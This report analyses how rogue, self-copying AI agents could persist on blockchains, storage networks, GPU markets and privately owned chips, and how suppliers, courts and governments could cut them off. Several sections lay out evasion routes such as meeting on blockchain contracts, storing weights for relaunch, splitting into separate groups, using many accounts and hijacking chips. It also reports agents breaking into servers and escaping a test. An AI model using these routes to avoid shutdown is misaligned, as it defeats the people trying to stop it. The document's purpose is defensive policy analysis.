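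Publishing orders on a blockchain also exposes them to investigators. An infected computer must find and decode each new server address, so a researcher with a sample of the malware can usually do the same and report the address to the hosting company as soon as it appears. If copies of a rogue agent used a contract as a meeting point, defenders could monitor it in the same way. They could not redirect it to a sinkhole, but a cooperative blockchain data service could tell them which network addresses had queried it. An agent with its own copy of the blockchain would leave no such record.

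### How much of these networks runs in the cloud

Storage networks rely heavily on the cloud companies they were meant to replace. Balduf and colleagues mapped the storage network IPFS 101 times in April and May 2023, finding about 25,800 machines each time. Commercial clouds hosted almost 80 per cent of the machines in the network's core, and three companies hosted 51.9 per cent. Nearly 95 per cent of the content was available from at least one cloud-hosted machine.

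An earlier study, *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022), put the cloud share below 3 per cent. Balduf and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the counting method. The earlier study counted every network address seen over a long period, so a home computer whose address kept changing was counted many times. Counting the machines in each snapshot better shows who keeps the network running on a normal day.

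Despite the 95 per cent figure, clouds may be unable to remove many of the files, because home computers may hold other copies. Blocking files at the gateways is more practical. In 2022 the main public gateway alone served 3.7 million users a week, according to *Towards Decentralised Cloud Storage with IPFS* (2022). Gateway operators already share a list of addresses to refuse, and because identical files have identical addresses, one report can block a file on every gateway that uses the list. However, changing a single character of the file gives it a new address, and the list doesn't affect machines that connect to IPFS directly.

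In November 2022, Hetzner, a German hosting company whose terms prohibited cryptocurrency nodes, cut off about a thousand validators of the Solana blockchain. Validators are the machines that check transactions and vote on new blocks, and their votes are weighted by the amount of Solana currency pledged to them. The validators hosted at Hetzner had roughly a fifth of the votes. Solana kept running, because it stops only when validators with more than a third of the votes are offline.

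Two or three large hosts acting together might have stopped Solana for a while. That would also have stopped every lawful payment on it, which is hard to justify to disable one contract. The older networks would be harder to stop. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, although some other blockchains have had several.

### What a rogue agent could keep there

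A storage network could hold an agent's instructions, notes and even its model. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model from Palisade's replication test takes up 54 gigabytes, which is large but not unusual for a file. Storing a model this way would matter mainly if the model were stolen, because recovering every copy would become practically impossible.

Public storage is a poor place for an agent's wallet keys because anyone who found a readable key could take the money. The agent could encrypt the key, but each running copy would then need a second key to unlock it, and police who captured the copy could capture that key too. An immutable contract can also hold money directly, though an issuer could still freeze any stablecoins in it.

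None of this lets the agent run on the blockchain. Ethereum measures computing work in units called gas. Brownworth and colleagues give a limit of 30 million gas per block, and a new block appears every 12 seconds. A language model mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results, and one multiplication plus one addition costs 8 gas. If nobody else used Ethereum, it could therefore carry out:

30,000,000 ÷ 12 ÷ 8 ≈ 310,000 such steps per second

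An H100 can do about 495 trillion, roughly 1.6 billion times as many. The 27-billion-parameter model needs about 27 billion steps to produce one token, a fragment of a word, so all of Ethereum would take a full day per token. Looking up the parameters, which this estimate ignores, would make it far slower. Ethereum has raised its limit since 2024, but even a tenfold increase would leave it at more than two hours per token. Adding computers to the network doesn't help, because they all repeat the same calculation.

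An agent saved on a permanent storage network is only a file until somebody runs it. If suppliers shut down every running copy, the file could not start a new one, but a person could download it and resume where the last copy had stopped, with its notes and any funds still in its contract. Permanent storage makes the agent easier to relaunch after all running copies are gone, but it does not raise the replication rate or lower the removal rate.

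### Four conditions for an "unstoppable" agent

Allen and colleagues name "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a danger of combining AI with cryptocurrency. An experiment by Suzuki (2026), described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, came close enough to this idea to show where it fails. Suzuki built an agent on a public test version of the Solana blockchain and, on 2 August 2026, permanently gave up the power to change the program that governs the agent.

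The agent has a tiny, untrained neural network whose 416 parameters are random numbers derived from the agent's secret key. Even at this size, the network runs on an ordinary computer outside the blockchain. That computer computes each step and sends the blockchain a short proof that it used the right parameters and followed the rules. The blockchain program checks the proof and the agent's signature, then records the new state. In its main test, the agent ran for 2.36 days, and its host software had to resume twice.

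Suzuki lists four conditions for the agent to keep going:

| Condition | What it requires | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The blockchain is running | Solana must keep producing blocks | Enough of its validators together |
| The agent has funds | Its account must stay above a fixed minimum | Whoever funds it, by stopping, unless somebody else pays |
| A computer produces the proofs | The neural network and proof software must run somewhere | The operator |
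| A registered key signs the agent's input | The holder must approve the data for every step | The operator, who holds this key too |

The operator can therefore stop the agent without doing anything on the blockchain, either by switching off the computer or by withholding the signature. If the computer were a rented server, its host could also stop the agent.

The program also enforces the condition on funds automatically. It charged the agent a fixed amount for each step, and after 168 steps the agent had enough left for about 32 more. When Suzuki drained another agent's account below the minimum, the program rejected that agent's next step. The money had no real value on the test network, and the agent could not earn any. Anyone could have topped up the account, so this limit would not stop a determined supporter from keeping the agent running.

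Suzuki warns that planned improvements to such agents could remove these controls one by one. An agent with its own income would not need a funder. If its secret key and proof-making were spread over many computers, no single operator could switch it off, and a committee could replace the one key that signs its input. Suzuki therefore argues for adding a group vote to pause the agent before adding income or replication. The program's author would have to include this vote before giving up control, because nobody could add it later. Even with these changes, the neural network would have to run on someone's computers.

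## Decentralised GPU markets and privately owned hardware

In a decentralised GPU market, many independent owners rent out AI chips, usually for cryptocurrency. Unlike a blockchain, it can supply enough computing power to run a language model. No single company owns all the chips, so none can switch them all off, but each owner can refuse or end jobs on their own chips.

### From order to running job

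Akash Network is a decentralised GPU market. *Are you a DePIN?* (2025), which classifies networks that reward people for sharing physical equipment, treats Akash as representative of similar services.

Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains how a rental works. The customer posts an order to Akash's blockchain, stating what hardware they need and the most they will pay. The order stays open for about five minutes, and chip owners, called providers, usually bid within two. When the customer accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease. The customer then sends detailed instructions directly to the provider, whose machines typically start the software within a minute.

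The customer pays in advance into an escrow account, which pays the provider about every six seconds. The account holds ACT, a credit worth about a dollar, which customers buy with a credit card on Akash's website or get by destroying AKT, the network's own cryptocurrency. The lease ends when the escrow runs out or either party closes it, though Akash describes closure by the provider as rare. The minimum deposit of about 5 ACT would pay for two H100s for between 40 minutes and an hour at the prices Palisade gives.

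SingularityNET sells the output of AI programs instead of time on a machine. According to Allen and colleagues, developers list their services and set a price per request in a token called AGIX. A smart contract holds the customer's payment and releases it on delivery. The program runs on the developer's own servers, so an agent that used such a service for planning would depend on a seller who could stop responding to its requests.

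### Who can refuse the job

| Who | What they can refuse on Akash | What the agent could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A bid, or a lease that is already running | Other providers |
| Data centre housing the provider's machines | Power and a network connection | Machines elsewhere |
| Whoever runs the website | Card payments and use of the site | Other software that sends orders to the blockchain |
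| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Sales of AKT | Tokens it already holds |
| Operators of the blockchain's computers | Transactions from a listed account, if enough of them agree | A new account |

Providers have the most direct control over who uses their hardware, but software bids on orders for them. Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service* describes how the software compares each order with the provider's GPU model, region, features and free capacity. To refuse a rogue agent automatically, the provider would also need a list of accounts to reject.

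Abuse complaints may take a while to reach a person. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* tells customers not to expect round-the-clock support and advises them to switch providers if theirs has not responded within 24 hours. Someone who is not a customer is unlikely to get a faster answer.

Akash has one large advantage for investigators, which is that its orders, bids and leases are on a public blockchain, whereas a large cloud company keeps its customer records private. An investigator who knows one of an agent's accounts can look up that account's leases, and the providers that hold them, without a court order. Providers also advertise their location, sometimes down to the data centre. An agent could open a separate account for each copy of itself, but payments between the accounts might still link them.

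The market could also build limits into its own rules. Allen and colleagues suggest capping agents' spending and automatically suspending an account when its spending suddenly speeds up. These measures would slow an agent that used one account, but would do much less against one that opened many, unless each new account cost money or required an identity check.

Exchanges could stop selling AKT, but that would harm every lawful customer of the network. Blocking only the wallets that rogue agents use would be fairer, but it would require someone to be able to identify them.

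### Advertised and usable chips

The number of chips a market advertises is a poor guide to how many an agent could use. Allen and colleagues warn that owners may misstate their machines' processing power or network connections. According to Akash Network's *Architectural Overview*, independent auditors can check a provider's hardware and record the result on the blockchain, and customers can choose to use only verified providers.

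Even a genuine chip may already be rented, or may be in a server with too few other free chips to run a large model. Suppose that a market advertises 1,000 H100s, customers have already rented 600, and a tenth of the rest are not what their owners claim. That leaves 360, enough for 180 copies of a model that needs two chips. If only half of those 360 are in servers with eight free chips, there are 22 such servers, enough for only 11 copies of a model that needs two whole servers.

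Allen and colleagues call for independent measurements of these networks. Until somebody makes them, any comparison with the large clouds by chip type would rest largely on what the owners advertise. Prices are also hard to compare, and Allen and colleagues point out that a low price per GPU-hour can mislead because customers care about how many tokens a dollar buys.

### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026 an agent called Automaton attracted wide attention because its developer, Sigil Wen, had designed it to pay for its own servers. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's documentation, each agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet when it first starts and then follows instructions from its creator. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, fund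 a new agent's wallet and write that agent's first instructions.

The agent's built-in rules forbid spam, fraud and unauthorised access to computers, and require it to accept being shut down rather than cause harm. But the code is open source, so anyone can run a version without these rules. An Automaton could also become a rogue agent because its design lets it keep running after its creator stops monitoring it.

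The agents ran on Conway Cloud, and Wen said he had bought additional servers for it. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that Conway Cloud sold servers and model access for stablecoins, without requiring an account or a know-your-customer check. It adds that nobody had verified whether the service could deliver at a meaningful scale.

In an interview on 19 February, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of agents were running. He had been loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards trying to keep up. The agents weren't necessarily losing money, because they may have been paying Conway in stablecoins while Wen paid his suppliers by card. But he was vague about which ways of earning money worked, and there seem to be no public figures for what the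 agents earned, how long they ran or how many survived.

Dune, a blockchain data company, counted about 21,000 agents in the registry that Automatons use on the Base network. The registry is open to other projects, so the count may include agents that aren't Automatons, as well as agents that are no longer running.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that the project lengthened the feedback loop between people and AI. He wanted Ethereum to provide guardrails for agents instead.

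### Conway as a chokepoint

While the agents ran on Conway Cloud, Wen could have stopped them by switching off his servers. Several other companies could have disrupted them. Conway offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each of which could have withdrawn access. Wen's banks could have declined his card payments, and a stablecoin issuer could have frozen the wallet where Conway collected its fees. Conway did not ask its customers to identify themselves, but it depended on suppliers who knew who Wen was.

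Conway also needed to know which wallet paid for which server. An enforcer with those records could look for the same wallets at other hosts.

This chokepoint would weaken if other companies copied the service. Automaton's code is public, so someone could adapt it to rent from a different host. Conway also offered Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that other hosts could run. With many such hosts, an enforcer would have to persuade each one separately, as with ordinary hosting companies.

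### Similar agents that had to pay their way

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about self-funding. The researchers kept six agents running for about twelve weeks and set up accounts for them, because phone verification and CAPTCHAs kept the agents from doing it themselves. None of the agents earned enough to keep going before exhausting a starting balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own initiative.

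Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. A model that was good at solving assigned tasks was much worse at finding tasks that would keep it running, and the internet offered agents very few ways to earn money. The OpenLife agents did prepare for losing a server. They devised a procedure in which the group first agrees that an agent's host has failed, after which an encrypted copy of the agent can move elsewhere. If agents used such a procedure widely, shutting down one server might prompt the other agents to start a replacement.

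iLands, a commercial platform for agents, appears more successful at first sight. Its founder's description, which Smith (2026) reposted in September after at least six of the agents had contacted him looking for freelance work, says that more than 27,000 agents live there and only 173 have run out of money. But each agent starts with credit worth $3 to $10 and spends about 23 cents a day on average, so it can last between 13 and 43 days without earning anything. The founder also says that the company covers much of the cost. The low number of failures may therefore reflect the company's generosity more than the agents' earnings.

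Another platform, build or die, lists 66 stopped agents in *The Graveyard*. Some stopped because their deposits ran out and others because their users ended them. Because the list covers only stopped agents, it can't show how often agents succeed.

Some self-copying programs would not need GPUs, so controls on AI chips would not affect them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents ordinary servers with bitcoin and uses them to deliver files. Its developers tested it on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live launch. The test could show whether the software's finances worked, but not how quickly real hosts would remove it.

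### Splitting a large model across sites

An agent that can't rent enough chips in one place could, in principle, split its model across servers in several places. Each server would hold some of the model's layers. For every token, it would run those layers and send the output to the next server.

Consider a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It takes up 10 terabytes. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes between them, so the model would fit on 20 servers with eight chips each, or 160 chips in all. If the intermediate result consists of 32,768 numbers of one byte each, every token requires about 32 kilobytes of traffic between neighbouring servers. A connection that carries one gigabyte per second could therefore handle:

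1,000,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 30,000 tokens per second

In practice it might manage half of that. Suppose the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, as some designs do. At two operations per parameter used, each server performs 250 billion operations per token, so 15,000 tokens a second would require:

15,000 × 250 billion = 3.75 quadrillion operations per second

This is between a fifth and a quarter of what eight H100s can do, so most of their computing power would be wasted, but the model would run. Even a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, could carry about 380 tokens a second, though the chips would then be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

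Delay is a greater obstacle than bandwidth. Allen and colleagues cite a figure of about 73 milliseconds between Amazon data centres on opposite coasts of the United States. If each of the 20 steps took that long, one token would take about 1.5 seconds. A model must finish each token before starting the next, so a single line of reasoning would produce about 59,000 tokens a day. Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent produces more than five million a day. The split model could match that total by working on about 85 tasks at once, but each task would still be slow. Putting the servers close together would reduce the delay but also make it easier for one country's police to seize them all.

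Splitting the model also exposes it to more takedowns, because losing any one server interrupts it. If each server lasts eight days on average, the first of the 20 will go after an average of:

8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 days, or about ten hours

A replacement server would have to load 500 gigabytes of parameters. That takes about eight minutes at one gigabyte per second, but 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. On the slower connection, the agent would typically lose another server before replacing the last one, unless it paid for spares in advance.

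### How model size changes the chokepoints

| Model | Chips | Rent per day at Palisade's prices | Where suppliers have most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen models in Palisade's test | One older GPU | $24–48 | Internet connection and any payments through regulated firms |
| Larger Qwen model in the same test | Two H100s | $120–192 | Hosts, GPU markets and payments |
| DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters | 16 H100s | $960–1,536 | Companies renting out whole servers |
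| Hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters | 160 H100s | $9,600–15,360 | Large clouds, data centres and the banks that handle large payments |

An agent that needs 160 chips must find many willing suppliers, earn thousands of dollars a day and replace each lost server quickly. A few large companies could plausibly stop it by refusing to deal with it. An agent that needs only one older chip could survive on a small income, and would still have many other suppliers to choose from if those companies refused it.

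The table describes current models. If a model that fits on one chip becomes as capable as today's large ones, the controls in the bottom rows will no longer restrict access to that level of ability. The largest models at that point would still be harder to run, so chip controls could keep rogue agents behind the best systems that companies operate.

### Chips that people own

Someone who already owns a suitable GPU doesn't need a GPU market. Allen and colleagues cite a developer's statement that its 40-billion-parameter model can run on an RTX 3090, a gaming card released in 2020. One of the six OpenLife agents used a 26-billion-parameter model on local hardware. No supplier keeps a complete list of who owns such cards, and confiscating them would mean taking them from many gamers, students and small businesses.

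An agent needs a person to buy the hardware, plug it in and keep it connected. That person can unplug the hardware, and investigators can look for them through purchases, payments or a network address. The difficult case is an owner who believes the machine is running ordinary business software, or who set it up and forgot about it.

Large private installations are easier to notice than small ones because they use more power. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 20 servers in the earlier example would need about 200 kilowatts, more than 100 average American homes use. A single gaming card uses less power than an electric heater.

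If an agent runs on hijacked chips, there is no seller to refuse it and no payment to block. Only the machine's owner, its network provider or whoever fixes the security flaw can then cut it off.

### Limiting the numbers or removing every copy

Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as agents that nobody can shut down. They ask how anyone could reliably detect and stop them on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene. They judge that agents can't yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, mainly because they struggle with identity checks. That judgement relies on the 2025 RepliBench tests and already looks dated, because the agents in Palisade's test spread by breaking into vulnerable servers, which required no identity check.

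*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agents can already buy computing power without the consent of any company or jurisdiction. Its examples are Venice.ai, which sells the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency, and Phala, a network of machines that use confidential computing. Confidential computing hides a program from the machine's owner, but the owner can still turn the machine off. Like Conway, Venice.ai is a named business with its own suppliers. An agent may not need a particular company's consent, but it still needs someone to keep the machine running.

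Enforcers could plausibly do a good job of denying chips to rogue agents. It is hard to prevent an agent from stealing money, but easier to stop it from spending that money on chips, because governments can regulate the businesses that sell them. An agent also becomes easier to find as it grows, because more copies mean more rentals, payments and complaints. If governments could agree to slow all AI development, they could probably also agree to deny chips to rogue agents.

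Sceptics reply that an enforcer would have to control everyone who rents or sells a server with eight H100s. In 2024, one customer reported renting three such servers without any identity check. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business. An agent could also operate as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so finding one would not expose the rest. Governments have often struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks organised this way.

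The sceptics doubt only that enforcers could find every copy of a rogue agent. They accept that suppliers could exclude rogue agents from most of the world's chips, and that the agents' position would get worse as manufacturers tracked newer chips more closely. Qu and colleagues take much the same view. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much harm the few remaining agents could do with the small models available to them.

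If an agent split into separate groups with no shared wallet or key, investigators would have to find each group separately. This would take longer and could let the average copy survive past the four-day limit in the earlier example. Each group would still die out if suppliers removed its copies faster than it made new ones.

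## Who may order a cut-off, and the cost of mistakes

How long a copy of a rogue agent keeps running depends partly on who has to approve shutting it down. A host that finds one on its own machines can shut it down without anyone's permission. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately if their use poses a security risk to others. Anyone else has to persuade or compel the host to act.

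| Who acts | On what basis | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its terms of service | Minutes after it decides | It can cut off only its own customers, and may choose not to |
| Court | A lawsuit or a criminal warrant | About a day in a well-prepared case | Somebody must have suffered harm, or there must be evidence of a crime |
| Sanctions authority | Laws on economic emergencies | As soon as it publishes a name | It needs a foreign person or interest to name |
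| Government with emergency powers | Laws on war or civil emergencies | Potentially hours | The threat must be severe |

Sanctions are poorly suited to rogue agents, because an agent with no owner has no nationality. The Treasury could still sanction a foreign host that refused to remove the agent.

### Powers over cloud operators

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain appears to let an official order a cloud operator to stop an AI workload simply because nobody controls it, though some existing powers come close.

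In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies but not to private companies. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during war or the threat of war, but nobody has tested whether that includes a data centre. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) considered the Defense Production Act, export controls and the main sanctions law particularly promising, but thought a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation.

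In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

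The legal basis was unclear. Two years earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) had stated that the export-control bureau lacked clear authority over transfers of AI systems themselves. The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any intention to create one. The administration hasn't published its framework, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders don't know which models it covers. An order like this also wouldn't affect a copy on somebody else's server.

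The EU's AI Act lets authorities require companies to withdraw an AI system or model from the market. For a risky AI system, a national authority can set a deadline of at most 15 working days. But these powers apply to those who develop, sell or use the system, which excludes a company that only rents out servers. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive is more useful here because it covers cloud companies and data centres. Authorities can give them binding instructions to prevent or remedy a security incident, with a deadline for complying. An agent that was breaking into other machines might justify such an instruction, but one that paid its bills and attacked nobody probably would not.

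In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. Ministers could use them to order data centres to disconnect machines the same day. The emergency must threaten serious damage, Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. No government used these powers in their first twenty years, even during the pandemic. The Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 included a narrower measure, which would let a judge order the suspension, for up to 12 months, of an internet address used for serious crime. Such an order would work well against a rogue agent's server, if police could show a crime.

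### Proposals before Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed several shutdown powers. None is law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published in July, since revised | July version: the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
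| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

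The July FRONTIER Act had more detailed limits. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify its order. Emergency orders required an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. As *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, a loss of control alone would trigger only a report. A quietly spreading agent might have thousands of copies by the time it met the emergency threshold.

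A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October has a similar threshold and would require a judge to make the decision, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

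The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a lower threshold. The department could act when a model pursued goals its developer did not intend, for instance by gaining access to its own weights. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users and confirm the shutdown. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A company that ignored the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

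The bill is weaker on detection, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If each copy of an agent made 0.25 new copies a day and none were removed, the number of copies would grow about 42-fold in that time. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's lawyers could at least have argued that the bill didn't apply.

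These bills are mostly about developers of very large models, which leaves a gap for small open-weight ones. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and the model must have taken over $100 million of computing power to develop. Officials could widen these definitions by rule. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's test learned from 36 trillion tokens, as the earlier Qwen3 models did, its training took:

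6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one-seventeenth of the threshold. California came closer to regulating hosts in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer rented enough computing power to train a very large model.

### No-IP: four million names offline

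In 2014, Microsoft did a great deal of damage by hastily taking over domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company. The numerical address of a home internet connection often changes, so No-IP gave customers a fixed name that followed the changes and let them reach a security camera or home server from elsewhere. Criminals used the same service to keep in touch with infected computers.

In June 2014, Microsoft sued over two families of malware and listed more than 18,000 No-IP names that the malware used. A federal judge granted an ex parte order on 26 June, before No-IP had heard about the case. Four days later, Microsoft took control of 23 of the company's domains. It planned to send traffic for the listed names to a sinkhole and all other traffic to the right address.

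Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the volume. No-IP said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. That is more than 200 other names for each one on Microsoft's list. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said the next morning that it had restored service, which No-IP disputed. No-IP had all its domains back by 3 July. The companies settled on 9 July, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

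The security company Kaspersky estimated that the seizure also disrupted at least a quarter of the sophisticated hacking groups it was tracking. But No-IP had its own abuse team and said that Microsoft had never contacted it. If Microsoft had emailed it the list, No-IP might have removed most of the names with little harm to anyone else. A court order had made the seizure lawful, but the judge had no way to test whether Microsoft's servers could handle the load.

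### Piracy Shield: blocking within 30 minutes

Italy's Piracy Shield makes mistakes for a different reason: it leaves almost no time to check. The system began in February 2024 to stop illegal streams of live football. Copyright owners enter a domain name or IP address into a platform run by AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator. Internet providers then have 30 minutes to block it, without a judge reviewing the request first.

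On 24 February 2024, the system blocked an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, a content delivery network. Many unrelated websites shared that address and became unreachable in Italy. On 19 October, the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people across the country couldn't get their files for hours. By early 2026, AGCOM reported that the system had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses.

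Researchers led by Raffaele Sommese of the University of Twente studied leaked lists of these blocks in 2025. They found that the blocks had affected hundreds of lawful websites and that illegal streamers moved to new addresses. The old addresses stayed blocked, which harmed whoever rented them next. A rogue agent that readily abandoned servers would cause the same problem, so a block on an address ought to expire once the host has removed the copy of the agent.

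Half an hour makes some sense for a football match, which is over in two hours. For an agent that makes 0.25 new copies a day, waiting four hours instead of 30 minutes would add an average of only 0.036 new copies for each one found. That is few enough to justify having a person check the request. If an agent could keep making a copy every 30 to 60 minutes, as in Palisade's laboratory test, the same delay would allow at least three more.

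### Making mistakes easier to undo

Suspending a server instead of deleting it keeps evidence for investigators, and an innocent customer loses some hours of service but no data. Choosing the smallest target that works also helps. For example, Microsoft's list of No-IP names was a much smaller target than the 23 domains.

Freezes can also expire by default. When a British bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it can report the payment to the National Crime Agency and hold it for up to seven working days while it waits for consent. If the agency refuses, the hold can continue for another 31 days, after which only a court can extend it. Shorter limits would suit freezes on a suspected rogue agent's payments, because its host may suspend it within days of a missed payment.

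A quick appeal can matter as much as accurate detection. In the earlier example with two independent signals, a supplier flagged about twelve innocent accounts for each rogue agent it found. If staff reviewed each suspension within four hours, those customers would lose a total of about 48 hours of service. If each review took five days, they would lose about 1,440 hours. In either case, the rogue agent would stay suspended during the review.

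Fear of lawsuits may also make suppliers slower to act. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, but Congress wrote it for content, and it is unclear how it applies to a paying customer's server. A specific legal protection for suspending suspected rogue agents would help. It should end if the supplier ignores evidence of a mistake, because otherwise the supplier would have little reason to review appeals.

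### Cut-offs without a court

Civil-liberties advocates object that losing a bank account or a server can silence or ruin people as effectively as a court judgment, without giving them a chance to respond first. The WikiLeaks blockade showed that companies can do this to a publisher under political pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech they dislike. But the line between a warning and a threat is often unclear, and the customer may never learn that an official contacted the company.

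In February 2022, during the truckers' protests in Ottawa, the Canadian government used emergency powers to tell banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without court orders, and protected banks that complied in good faith. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The emergency ended after nine days. In January 2024, long after the freeze had served its purpose, the Federal Court ruled that the government had not been justified in declaring the emergency and that parts of the financial measures violated constitutional rights. An appeal court upheld the decision two years later.

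The reply is that a rogue agent has no livelihood or political opinions to protect, and that a judge can review a suspension afterwards. This is convincing when the supplier has identified the account correctly. When it hasn't, the suspension harms a person, so the strength of the reply depends on how quickly that person can get a decision. A reasonable compromise would let a supplier suspend a server at once, but any official who requested the suspension would have to put the request in writing and get a court's approval within a few days. This would be demanding but possible, since the fastest civil orders take a day.

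### Last resorts

If targeted takedowns failed and a dangerous agent spread worldwide, governments would have much cruder options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examined three that a government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. It found none of them reliable or effective, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

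The first is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. It produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. A 1962 American test put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The effect on any particular data centre would be hard to predict, because shielding can protect computers, and fibre-optic cables don't pick up the pulse. Damage to hospitals and water supplies could kill many people, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate.

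A global internet shutdown would avoid the explosion, but no single party could carry one out, because the internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks and most of them would have to disconnect. A shutdown would stop payments, deliveries and much else. It would also prevent hosts and police from sharing the addresses of copies of the agent. Any copy with its own model and power supply could keep running offline.

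The third option is a specialised AI tool that searches for the agent's copies and disables them. It would have to enter machines without their owners' permission and spread at least as widely as its target, so a flaw in it could create a second program that nobody could stop. It would also have to defeat an agent that had already got past other defences.

One advantage of the pulse and the shutdown over ordinary takedowns is that nobody has to find the copies first. But neither would erase every disk. Once power and connections returned, surviving copies could start again, and hosts would still have to find and remove them.
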